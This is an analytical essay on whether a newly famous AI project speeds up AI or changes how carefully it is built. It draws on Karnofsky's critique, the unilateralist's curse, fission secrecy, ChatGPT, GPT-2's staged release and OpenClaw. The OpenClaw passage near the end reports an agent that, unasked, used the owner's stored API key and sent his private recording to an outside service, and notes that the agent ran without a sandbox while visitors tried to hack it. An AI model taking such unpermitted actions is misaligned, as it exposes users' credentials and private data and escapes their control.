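*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* was written after its author read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the history of the field, and came away thinking that Yudkowsky's record, and to some extent that of the community around him, was worse than expected. The paper acknowledges that readers need to know how its examples were chosen to judge how typical they are. The method of selection matters because anyone who searches decades of a prolific writer's early work for mistakes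 will find some.

A defender of the power of one argument can reply that Yudkowsky was not permanently clueless, since he found specific errors and corrected them, and his later view may be closer to the truth. This is a fair point about his beliefs, but correcting them may not undo the effects of earlier actions. Recruits who joined to hasten AI may have stayed in the field, and published methods remain available.

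Opinion changed similarly about whether anyone could stop AI. Muehlhauser argued in 2012 that a worldwide ban was unenforceable. He reasoned that governments can track the rare materials and heavy equipment needed for nuclear weapons, but AI research needs only a few computers, and inspectors could not tell dangerous programs from harmless ones before anyone had built the dangerous kind. The evidence that leading models depend on enormous amounts of compute weakens the first half of his argument, since large data centres are easier to find than a few computers. A project that had used its fame in 2012 to dismiss a ban would have been defending a position that its own allies later gave up.

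### Whether an advocate harmed his own cause

A project may also be unsure whether the way it presents itself helps or harms its cause. Jonah S., a doctoral student in pure mathematics in 2010, had met many clever people who he wished would take existential risk more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe his claims, and Jonah S. thought this made them less willing to consider the subject than if they had never heard of him. He added that people with no opinion of Yudkowsky avoided the subject so that others would not associate them with him. He concluded that donating to the Institute probably increased existential risk, and suggested that donors withhold their money until the Institute required its staff to be much more careful about claims that outsiders would find incredible.

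Jonah S. reported two answers from the Institute's supporters. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow there, agreed that the Institute had done some damage to the cause but thought the overall effect was good. Vassar, if Jonah S. understood him correctly, thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be of much use, which Jonah S. found hard to believe.

Shulman and Jonah S. disagreed about whether startling statements gain a project more help than they lose it. Suppose a statement puts off 50 able people and attracts five. It does more good than harm only if each of the five contributes over ten times as much as each of the 50 would have. One reader who commented on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* had become interested in AI risk because of Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, so Yudkowsky did attract people. Jonah S. accepted this but thought that on average Yudkowsky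 repelled them. Neither Shulman nor Jonah S. had counted, and Jonah S. was generalising from the people he had happened to meet.

Other commenters disagreed about whether a more cautious manner would help. One used to worry that Yudkowsky would dodge awkward questions in his video debates, and was relieved when he answered them candidly and sounded reasonable. This commenter argued that listeners notice insincerity and respect a speaker less for it. Another pointed out that someone who thinks you are mad gives no less money than someone who has never heard of you, so a project that depends on donations can gain by provoking strong reactions. The reply was that the opinions of officials, investors and bright students choosing a career also matter, and donations cannot make up for their contempt.

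Even friendly audiences are hard to predict. A commenter on Muehlhauser's reply to Karnofsky described two ways supporters might react when a charity explains itself in detail. In the first, they give more because they better understand what their money does. In the second, they already like the charity, and each further statement gives them another thing to disagree with. The commenter worried that the second was closer to the truth.

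Jonah S. soon had to apply his advice to himself, and *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* listed eight mistakes in his series of posts. He had started the series during the Institute's annual conference, when the staff were too busy to respond, and some readers took this for a planned attack. He had criticised without praising, and had not shown a draft to any of the Institute's supporters. When he later talked at length with Shulman, he learned that he had misread some of the Institute's policies and had not known about several activities he now considered valuable. In 2014 he added a note to the original post saying that his concerns were legitimate but less significant than he had thought, and that they no longer applied to the organisation.

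So his estimate of whether the Institute did harm had depended on facts he could have learned by sending one person a draft. This supports the view that some uncertainty about the direction of a project's influence can be resolved. It also suggests that critics of a project's publicity are about as likely to misjudge its influence as the project is.

*Please Be Serious* makes a later version of this complaint, arguing that each of Yudkowsky's public appearances hurts the cause of AI safety because he has no degree, is not a charismatic speaker and sometimes wears ostentatious hats that distract reporters. His defenders reply that far fewer people would have heard of the problem without him. Both sides could be right, because the critics compare him with a better spokesman in the same interview, while his defenders compare the actual world with one in which he never wrote anything.

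### Karnofsky's review of the Institute

Karnofsky raised the more serious possibility in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the Institute's technical approach could increase the danger. He imagined that the Institute had built a superhuman AI with goals it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if the Institute then switched the AI on. He noted that cryptographers have decades of practice at proving that codes are secure, yet they still discover that a proof was wrong or that they had defined security badly. Complex plans usually fail unless people can test them and learn from the results, and the first real test of this AI would have been its launch.

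Karnofsky thought the Institute was neglecting a safer design, which he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but a tool then explains the calculation to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that a very capable tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent, and might make all earlier theories of Friendliness unnecessary. In his view, by assuming that advanced AI would be an agent, the Institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

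Karnofsky did not expect the Institute to have much effect. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant, and he compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. But if the Institute's work did affect the risk of extinction, he thought it would increase that risk.

His judgement damages the "power of one" argument even though he thought the project would most likely have no effect. Suppose the chance of any effect is 5 per cent, and harm is four times as likely as an equal benefit. The expected effect is then a loss equal to 3 per cent of the amount at stake. A lower chance of any effect would make the loss smaller but would not turn it into a gain. Anyone who argues from a small chance of enormous influence therefore has to defend the claim that the influence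 would do more good than harm, even if the project will probably make no difference.

After reading a draft of the review, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct, especially about the Institute's past competence, or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. In his published reply, he agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard and that theory could reduce the risk but not eliminate it. He also added ways Friendly AI could fail that Karnofsky had not listed. On tool AI, he relied largely on Yudkowsky's separate answer, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He wrote that tools have hidden dangers of their own, so people will need experts in the safety of powerful AI whether they build tools or agents. He also argued that agents are more powerful, which gives developers a reason to build them. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to make only tools,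 a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

Karnofsky had anticipated part of this, arguing that a team reckless enough to launch an agent to win a race would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of Friendliness. He thought security measures that stop such a team would be better protection. After reading the Institute's replies, he still believed its approach was more dangerous than ordinary software development.

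Muehlhauser was right that developers would want agents, as OpenClaw's popularity shows, but this does not settle whether the Institute's work reduced the risk. The theory made agents safer if it mainly helped careful teams that were going to build them anyway, but it increased the risk, as Karnofsky feared, if it persuaded people who would have built tools that they could safely build agents. The Institute could not have found out which had happened by examining its own intentions. Karnofsky wanted it to seek outside judgement by winning endorsements from impressive people who had examined its arguments and by producing harmless innovations whose success anyone could check. He also suggested that donors who cared about existential risk could put their money in a fund until a stronger organisation appeared.

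### Many projects making the same judgement

A project may weigh the evidence carefully and still contribute to a bad result, because it is not the only one deciding. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is a group of scientists who have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. If one scientist thinks publishing the details would help vaccine research, that scientist can publish them even if most of the group think it would be a disaster.

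Suppose ten AI projects have each discovered the same method, and that announcing it would do harm. Each project independently judges whether to announce it, with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that an announcement would be good. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one announces it is about 65 per cent. With 20 projects, that rises to about 88 per cent. No project in this example is selfish or especially careless, but whichever one most overestimates the value of an announcement decides the outcome for all of them.

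The curse is worst when one announcement does all the damage. Projects that rely on the same sources tend to make the same mistakes, and in the extreme case all ten are right or wrong together. The chance of at least one harmful announcement then falls from 65 to 10 per cent, but when the projects are wrong, all ten go ahead. The average number of harmful announcements is one whether the projects err together or independently. If each further announcement adds to the harm, as it might by drawing new investors into a race, shared mistakes don't reduce the average harm.

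Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should give some weight to what the others would decide. The simplest way to follow it is to require agreement. The table assumes that each project has a 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful announcement, as before, and a 70 per cent chance of approving a beneficial one.

| Projects that must approve | Chance that a harmful announcement goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial one goes ahead |
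|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| At least two | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three | 7% | 99.8% |
| At least six | About 1 in 7,000 | 85% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 3% |

In the table, asking for two further opinions removes most of the danger and blocks very few worthwhile announcements, while requiring unanimity blocks nearly all of them. Real consultation has drawbacks that the table leaves out. A project that asks its rivals whether to publish a method has to tell them something about it, and a rival may object because it wants the method for itself. Consultation also takes time, and a newly famous project may have only a day before a reporter's deadline.

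A project that cannot consult anyone can require stronger reasons before it acts. Sensible bidders for an oil field are similarly cautious when they all have only rough estimates of its value. The winner is usually the bidder who has overestimated most, so each bids less than their estimate. If each of the ten projects raised its standard until the chance of wrongly approving a harmful announcement fell from 10 to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one went ahead would fall from 65 to just under 10 per cent. The projects would also reject more good ideas, but if each approved a beneficial announcement only 20 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one made it would still be 89 per cent.

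This remedy works only if the others adopt it. If nine projects become stricter and the tenth does not, the chance of a harmful announcement is still about 18 per cent, and most of that risk comes from the tenth. One laboratory can hold back a system, as OpenAI did in 2019 with the full version of its language model GPT-2, but that does not stop another from releasing something similar.

Deferring to the group is also a bad habit when the group is wrong. In 2000, most of the people Yudkowsky respected on the subject wanted the Singularity to come soon, so a Singularitarian who followed the majority would have helped to hasten it. The curse can also block good actions. If a safety standard needs the cooperation of all ten projects, the most pessimistic project decides, and good standards fail too often. "The Unilateralist's Curse" therefore does not advise people always to hold back, because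 the remedy depends on whether one project acting alone can start something or stop it.

The easiest safeguard for a project that has just become famous is to ask a few outsiders before it says anything it cannot take back. Their opinions are most useful if they learned about AI from different people than the founders did. Advisers from the same mailing list as the founders would probably share their mistakes, so consulting them would reduce the chance of a harmful announcement by much less than the table shows.

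## Evidence on timing: did publicity change the pace?

The growth in AI activity after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 doesn't by itself show that the launch brought the Singularity closer. If one project's publicity changed the date, the pace of progress should have changed soon afterwards, allowing for the months it takes to buy chips and train a model. There should also be a plausible route from the publicity to the change, such as an investor who read about the project and then paid for a data centre. Even then, somebody else might have set off the same events a little later, so it helps to compare the project with a rival in a similar position that handled publicity differently.

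Nuclear fission is a useful older case because physicists argued in 1939 about whether to publish, and some published while others held back.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element, which meant that the uranium nucleus had split. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, had thought of such a reaction in 1933 and feared that Germany would build the bomb first. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong team in Paris, and suggested keeping any results about these neutrons out of the journals.

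Joliot's team found the neutrons and published on 18 March. Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen them at Columbia University about two weeks earlier, and Enrico Fermi's group there had similar results. The Americans sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor to hold them, while a colleague cabled Paris to propose that everyone delay publication. Joliot's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but "too late", since an American news service had already reported similar work. The Americans had also published by 22 April, when Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released 3.5 neutrons on average, well above the modern figure of about 2.4.

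Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office that nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than any in use. Physicists in Göttingen had separately alerted the education ministry, and officials met in Berlin on 29 April. The timing, and the fact that the warnings came from physicists, fit the idea that open publication helped start the German project.

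Joliot's own decision to publish probably made little difference, though. Several groups had found the neutrons within weeks of one another, and the German physicists von Droste and Reddemann published their own measurement that year. If Joliot had waited, German officials might have heard about the neutrons a few months later than they did. The army took charge of the research only around the outbreak of war in September, so even that delay might not have changed when serious work began.

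Szilard had more success in 1940 at keeping a less glamorous result secret. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water works but is rare and expensive. Graphite is cheap, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured the absorption at Columbia and found it encouragingly low. Szilard wanted to withhold the figure. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed after a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him to.

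In January 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and got a figure that was much too high, apparently because his graphite was impure. The Germans relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs and bombers attacked in 1943, and they never had a working reactor. Fermi's team started a graphite reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

Historians disagree about how much the missing American figure mattered. Hans Bethe, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, later blamed Bothe's error for the German decision against graphite. If he was right, Szilard's secrecy may have delayed the Germans considerably, because the American result would have given Bothe a reason to check his samples. But according to the historian Mark Walker, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had worked out that impurities explained Bothe's result, and army officials knew that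 purer graphite might work. They chose heavy water because they expected purification to cost too much. If so, they would have learned little from an American paper, although proof that graphite worked might have made the expense look more worthwhile.

Either way, the delay applies to a German reactor, and a bomb was much further off. In early 1942 the German army concluded that nuclear weapons would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the project. Germany spent a tiny fraction of the about $2 billion that the United States spent on its bomb. The two countries make a poor comparison because they differed in money and staff as well as in what they knew about graphite. Szilard's secrecy could have delayed a German reactor by a year or more, or not at all, and it probably had little effect on when Germany could have built a bomb.

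Silence can also give information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He wrote to Stalin that this pointed to a secret bomb project.

The two results fit Clancy's finding that people often make big discoveries independently but rarely duplicate smaller ones. Everyone in the field could see that the neutrons mattered, so withholding the neutron result would have gained only weeks or months. The behaviour of pure graphite was a technical detail that a competent rival got wrong. A newly famous AI project that wants to slow its rivals may achieve more by withholding a tricky technical detail than by hiding its main idea, which others are probably close to finding.

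### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become famous. The company called it a research preview and built it on GPT-3.5, a family of language models that outside programmers could already use. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. The bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after the launch.

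According to a 2023 report by Kevin Roose in *The New York Times*, OpenAI had been preparing to release its next model, GPT-4, but some executives worried that another company would release a chatbot first. Staff got ChatGPT ready in about two weeks. Competition was therefore partly responsible for the launch, though many people blame the launch for starting that competition.

Google reacted quickly. *The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but let the public try it only in limited tests. It announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories. Microsoft, meanwhile, had added a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology to its search engine, and its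 chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

Spending on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) also rose afterwards. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. Stanford University's *AI Index* put private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion for 2023, about eight times the figure for 2022, even though private investment in AI as a whole fell. In May 2023 the chip designer Nvidia forecast quarterly sales of about $11 billion, when analysts had expected about $7 billion.

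Some of this would have happened anyway. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, that Microsoft was in advanced talks to put more money into OpenAI. The stock market provides a cleaner test because investors did not expect the launch. The economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang (2023) compared companies whose employees do work that generative AI could affect with companies whose employees don't. After the launch, shares in the more exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day. So the publicity changed what investors believed, but the study measured the value of companies that might use AI and offers little evidence of how much faster anyone built it.

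Anthropic is the closest example of a rival that chose differently. The company wrote in a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also wrote that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

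Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in the summer of 2022 may have delayed the rush of interest in chatbots, but only until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. The delay was at most four or five months, and even that assumes a chatbot from a little-known company would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

### Whether the launch started a race

In early 2023 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI had sped up AI and wrecked earlier hopes of avoiding a race. He noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he thought they had probably overreacted. This 12-year change is a poor measure of how far the actual date moved, because ChatGPT may have shown forecasters that AI was already further along than they had thought, without making it advance any faster.

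His readers disagreed about how much difference OpenAI had made. One doubted that it had accelerated anything by more than 12 months. Another asked who had ever been trying to avoid a race, since Nvidia, the big technology companies and academics certainly had not. A third said that several groups were close to the front and would not slow down just because OpenAI did. But another reader thought the real escalation was commercial, because everyone could now see how much money a better AI would make, and that Microsoft's taunting of Google was possibly a bigger step than GPT-3. Another quoted a report that Elon Musk was recruiting researchers to develop an alternative to ChatGPT. Musk founded xAI later that year, so ChatGPT's launch probably affected when at least one large competitor entered the field.

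Good evidence supports the claim that a similar product was only months away. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. If GPT-4 would have caused the same sensation without ChatGPT before it, ChatGPT's earlier launch brought the race forward by about three and a half months. Claude was also ready, and Google had the technology for Bard.

But a company may keep an existing product in the laboratory for a long time. Google kept LaMDA from general release for a year and a half, and its executives told staff in December 2022 that a mistake would harm Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Two of LaMDA's developers had already left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Meta had put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in August. Neither release caused a "code red". Companies could therefore have gone on releasing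 chatbots for some time without a rush of investment, until one was good enough and easy enough to use.

ChatGPT probably brought the commercial race forward by between three months and a year. The lower figure assumes that GPT-4 would have had the same effect, and the upper one allows for Google and Anthropic waiting longer without pressure from a competitor. Both estimates are for the start of the race, and how much sooner advanced AI arrives depends on what the companies did with the extra time.

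### Measured progress before and after

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the record rose by about 8 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that.

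The bend comes 16 months after the launch of ChatGPT. Part of that gap is expected, because companies that decided to spend more in early 2023 still had to order chips, build data centres and train models. The date of the bend is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which excludes the launch but includes the period when Google and Microsoft were reacting to it.

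The yearly gains make the delay easier to see. The first row below comes from the same analysis, and the others come from an Epoch AI update that uses data from September 2026.

| Year to mid-March | Record at the start | Record at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 7 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Less than 1 |
| 2025 | Claude 3 Opus | o1 | 16 |
| 2026 | o1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 16 |

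The record score hardly rose in the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. Publicity cannot have caused the seven-point rise in the year before either, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out. But GPT-4's true score could plausibly lie anywhere from about 121 to 130. If it is near the bottom of that range, progress in the following year was much faster than the table suggests.

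Another explanation for the rise in the third row is that OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models in September 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress and tested how well each one predicted later data. On three of the measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In the September update, Epoch AI puts the reasoning models' rate at 14 points a year, against 6 for other models.

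Reasoning models may even explain why the bend seems to come five months before the first of them. The first analysis required the two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump, and a jump would have made the fitted line start rising too early.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI warns that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect acceleration reliably. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.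 If ChatGPT's publicity had sped up AI simply by paying for more of everything, the gains should have been more even across different kinds of work.

However, the new methods are hard to separate from the new money. Google researchers had shown in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, so the basic idea behind reasoning models is older than ChatGPT and the publicity around it. Turning that idea into a leading product took expensive experiments, and OpenAI could afford more of them once it had Microsoft's investment and millions of paying customers. Publicity might therefore have brought reasoning models forward by some months.

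A forum post, *General capability*, also questions the index itself, comparing it with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. If points near the top of the scale are easier to gain, part of the acceleration comes from how the scale is built. Epoch AI notes in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that looking for one sharp bend is a simplification, and that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

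METR's time horizon avoids the first problem because its unit is working time. Its growth also sped up, from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year by early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, which roughly doubles the pace. Using somewhat older data, Epoch AI found that the pace rose by a smaller amount, 40 per cent, starting in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up too large a share of spending on computation to keep expanding so quickly.

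The best statistical evidence that publicity affected the pace comes from hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added to the world's supply each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The surge came in the year after the launch, as expected if publicity worked by attracting investors. If these quarterly additions had grown at the later rate in 2023 too, they would have taken almost a year longer to reach their end-of-2023 level.

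That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Nvidia designed its H100 chip well before anyone knew of ChatGPT. The chip went on sale in late 2022 and could do about three times as much of the relevant arithmetic per second as the one it replaced. Some of the sixfold growth therefore reflects better chips, many of which customers would have bought without the publicity. Added capacity also improves models only after a delay, and only if developers use it well.

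The newest figures are less informative about 2022. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, against 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues say this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but caution that it is one data point. The trend line published in September gives about 168 for that date, so the model was roughly five months ahead of that trend.

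Another study points to a different cause for the recent pace. METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, The Indian Express, 2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. A comparison of progress before and after ChatGPT's launch that included these months could wrongly credit the launch with a speed-up that began three years later.

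METR could say this much because it had access to unreleased models and to staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain how to interpret it. Nobody has published a comparable study of 2023. The most useful evidence would be the budgets and release plans that Google and others drew up before the launch, which would show what they intended to do without it.

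### How large a shift the evidence could detect

If ChatGPT's launch caused all of the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, it had brought progress forward by about 17 months by December 2025. The record was then about 12 points above the old trend, which rose 8 points a year. On these data, 17 months is the upper limit for ChatGPT's effect, unless progress would otherwise have slowed down. If publicity accounted for a quarter of the acceleration and reasoning methods for the rest, the shift was about four months.

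A shift of four months would be very hard to detect. For models without reasoning, Epoch AI would expect 90 per cent of new records at the end of 2023 to fall within about six points of the trend line. Progress was about six points a year, so a model could arrive 11 months early or late without looking unusual.

A lasting change of pace is easier to detect because its effect accumulates. The central estimate of the speed-up is 1.85 times, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.1, based on only 17 record scores. With data this noisy, an increase of less than about 40 per cent would be hard to tell from none. A 40 per cent increase over the 20 months from April 2024 to December 2025 adds up to eight months of extra progress. The statistics could probably reveal a shift of eight months or more, but not whether publicity or a new training method had caused it.

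ChatGPT was an extreme case of sudden fame, yet its probable effect on the date is near or below this limit. Most projects that become famous will attract far less money. If one of them raised the field's compute by 1 per cent, the earlier calculation gives a shift of about three days, which no index of this kind could detect.

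## Evidence on safety: did publicity change how carefully AI was built?

There is no index of how carefully people build AI, so a change in safety is even harder to measure than a change in the Singularity's date. Individual decisions are easier to trace. OpenAI's handling of the language model GPT-2 in 2019, Peter Steinberger's handling of OpenClaw in early 2026 and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 all drew wide attention, and other developers had to decide how to respond. Any difference between what they did and what they would have done otherwise is evidence of an effect.

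### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of coherent text. The full version had 1.5 billion weights, but OpenAI published only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the larger one to produce misleading news, spam and fake accounts.

OpenAI announced the model and explained why it was holding it back, rather than publishing everything, as AI researchers usually did, or keeping quiet until it had studied the dangers. A forum post from that summer, *the hacker learns to trust*, reproduces its reasons. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that some other researchers could rebuild the model, but it expected that only a few could at first, and it wanted to give the field time to discuss when to withhold results.

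The main reaction in the news and on Twitter was to accuse OpenAI of a publicity stunt. The accusation is hard to test, because a company that wanted attention would have made much the same announcement as one that wanted a debate. But it did discourage caution, since the next laboratory that considered delaying a model knew that reporters might mock it.

OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in stages over nine months while it studied misuse with outside partners. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), mentions two other groups that were similarly cautious. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their model Grover in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. This is some evidence that others followed OpenAI's example. But Grover's makers built it to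 write fake news so that they could learn to detect it, and they had their own reasons to be careful.

Connor Leahy, a university student, thought OpenAI had chosen wrongly. In June 2019 he announced that he had rebuilt the full model and would release it on 1 July. The work had taken him about 200 hours and €600 to €800. Google lent him the expensive hardware for free, through a programme that required no formal qualifications. He explained his reasons at length and invited readers to talk him out of it.

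Three OpenAI employees talked with Leahy for an hour. He found them open and respectful, but he still meant to release the model. Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the former Singularity Institute), then persuaded him with an argument that barely concerned GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers should already be used to respecting one another's safety concerns. Six days after his first post, Leahy said he would keep the model private.

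Readers disagreed about why Leahy had changed his mind. One thought it helped that important people had taken him seriously, and guessed that he would have released the model out of spite if he had met the same argument as an insult on an anonymous message board. Another thought he should have written to OpenAI privately before announcing a release date. But Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy had not gone public. Publicity put Leahy in touch with strangers who could answer him, and their courtesy probably helped.

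His decision had almost no direct effect because the copy was poor. In a follow-up post, *Addendum*, he reported the copy's perplexity scores, which measure how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better).

| Test text | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText2) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| Passages from novels (LAMBADA) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Newspaper articles (PTB) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

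Leahy thought his copy was no more dangerous than the small version OpenAI had already published, and perhaps less so. He still kept it private because somebody might have used it as a shortcut to a better model, and because releasing it would have undermined his point about norms.

Two months later, two master's students at Brown University made the opposite choice and published their copy of OpenAI's model. They had never worked on language models before, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2*, and they trained the copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It performed about as well as OpenAI's model on most of their tests. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to rebuild, and that rebuilding it was not difficult. They also thought large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help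 defenders.

The Brown students had tried several times, without success, to reach OpenAI's researchers with technical questions, whereas OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost at once. A conversation might not have changed the students' minds, but it would have taken OpenAI little effort. The students also took much of their code from Grover, so one cautious laboratory's openness about its methods made it easier to get around OpenAI's delay.

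OpenAI published the full model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. The Brown students had released their version about six months after OpenAI's announcement, so the policy kept a model of this quality from the public for about that long. If Leahy's copy had worked, his restraint would have accounted for less than two of those months. GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, so the delay itself prevented little. Any larger effect on safety would have to come from lasting habits that the policy created.

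Those habits were weaker than Leahy had hoped. OpenAI let outsiders use its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers, and in July 2020 a group of volunteers formed EleutherAI to build a public copy. Leahy was a co-founder, according to the Improve the News Foundation. He could believe, without contradicting himself, that researchers should respect a few months' delay for testing but not a company's indefinite control of its product. But outsiders can have trouble telling the two apart for a long time.

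Staged release also proved fragile. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them after 12 days, though substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Cheaper computing also shortened the time a delay could gain. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a model of GPT-2's class at around $20. He also quoted Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI employees who had talked to Leahy, who compared thinking about AI to trading shares, where people can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

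Companies kept the part of the practice that suited them commercially. A company that sells access to a model has a financial reason to keep the weights private, which also makes it easy to admit users gradually. GPT-2 made this easier to defend as a safety measure, but OpenAI would probably have done it anyway once its models were worth money.

### OpenClaw

Steinberger is a much closer match to the obscure developer in the power of one argument. He had sold his software company and lost interest in programming for several years. He recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that in April 2025 he wanted an AI assistant but assumed all the big laboratories would build one. By November no such assistant existed, so he spent an hour connecting the messaging service WhatsApp to a coding agent on his computer, using only parts that were already available to anyone.

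On a trip to Marrakesh, Steinberger absent-mindedly sent the agent a voice message, which he had not built it to handle. The agent replied anyway, after identifying the file's format, converting it, finding his access key for OpenAI's services on his computer and using the key to get a transcript. Steinberger was very impressed, though a security specialist might have been alarmed that the agent had used a credential and sent a private recording to an outside company without asking.

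Around the start of January 2026, he put the agent on a public chat server. He had not yet built a sandbox, which would have kept the agent from touching the rest of the computer, and had only told it to listen to no one but him. Some visitors tried to hack it while others watched him work. He thinks this was when people understood what the agent could do, and its popularity grew from there. He could have waited for the sandbox, or shown the agent on a computer that held nothing private. Either would have been safer but probably less exciting, since much of the agent's appeal was how much it could access.

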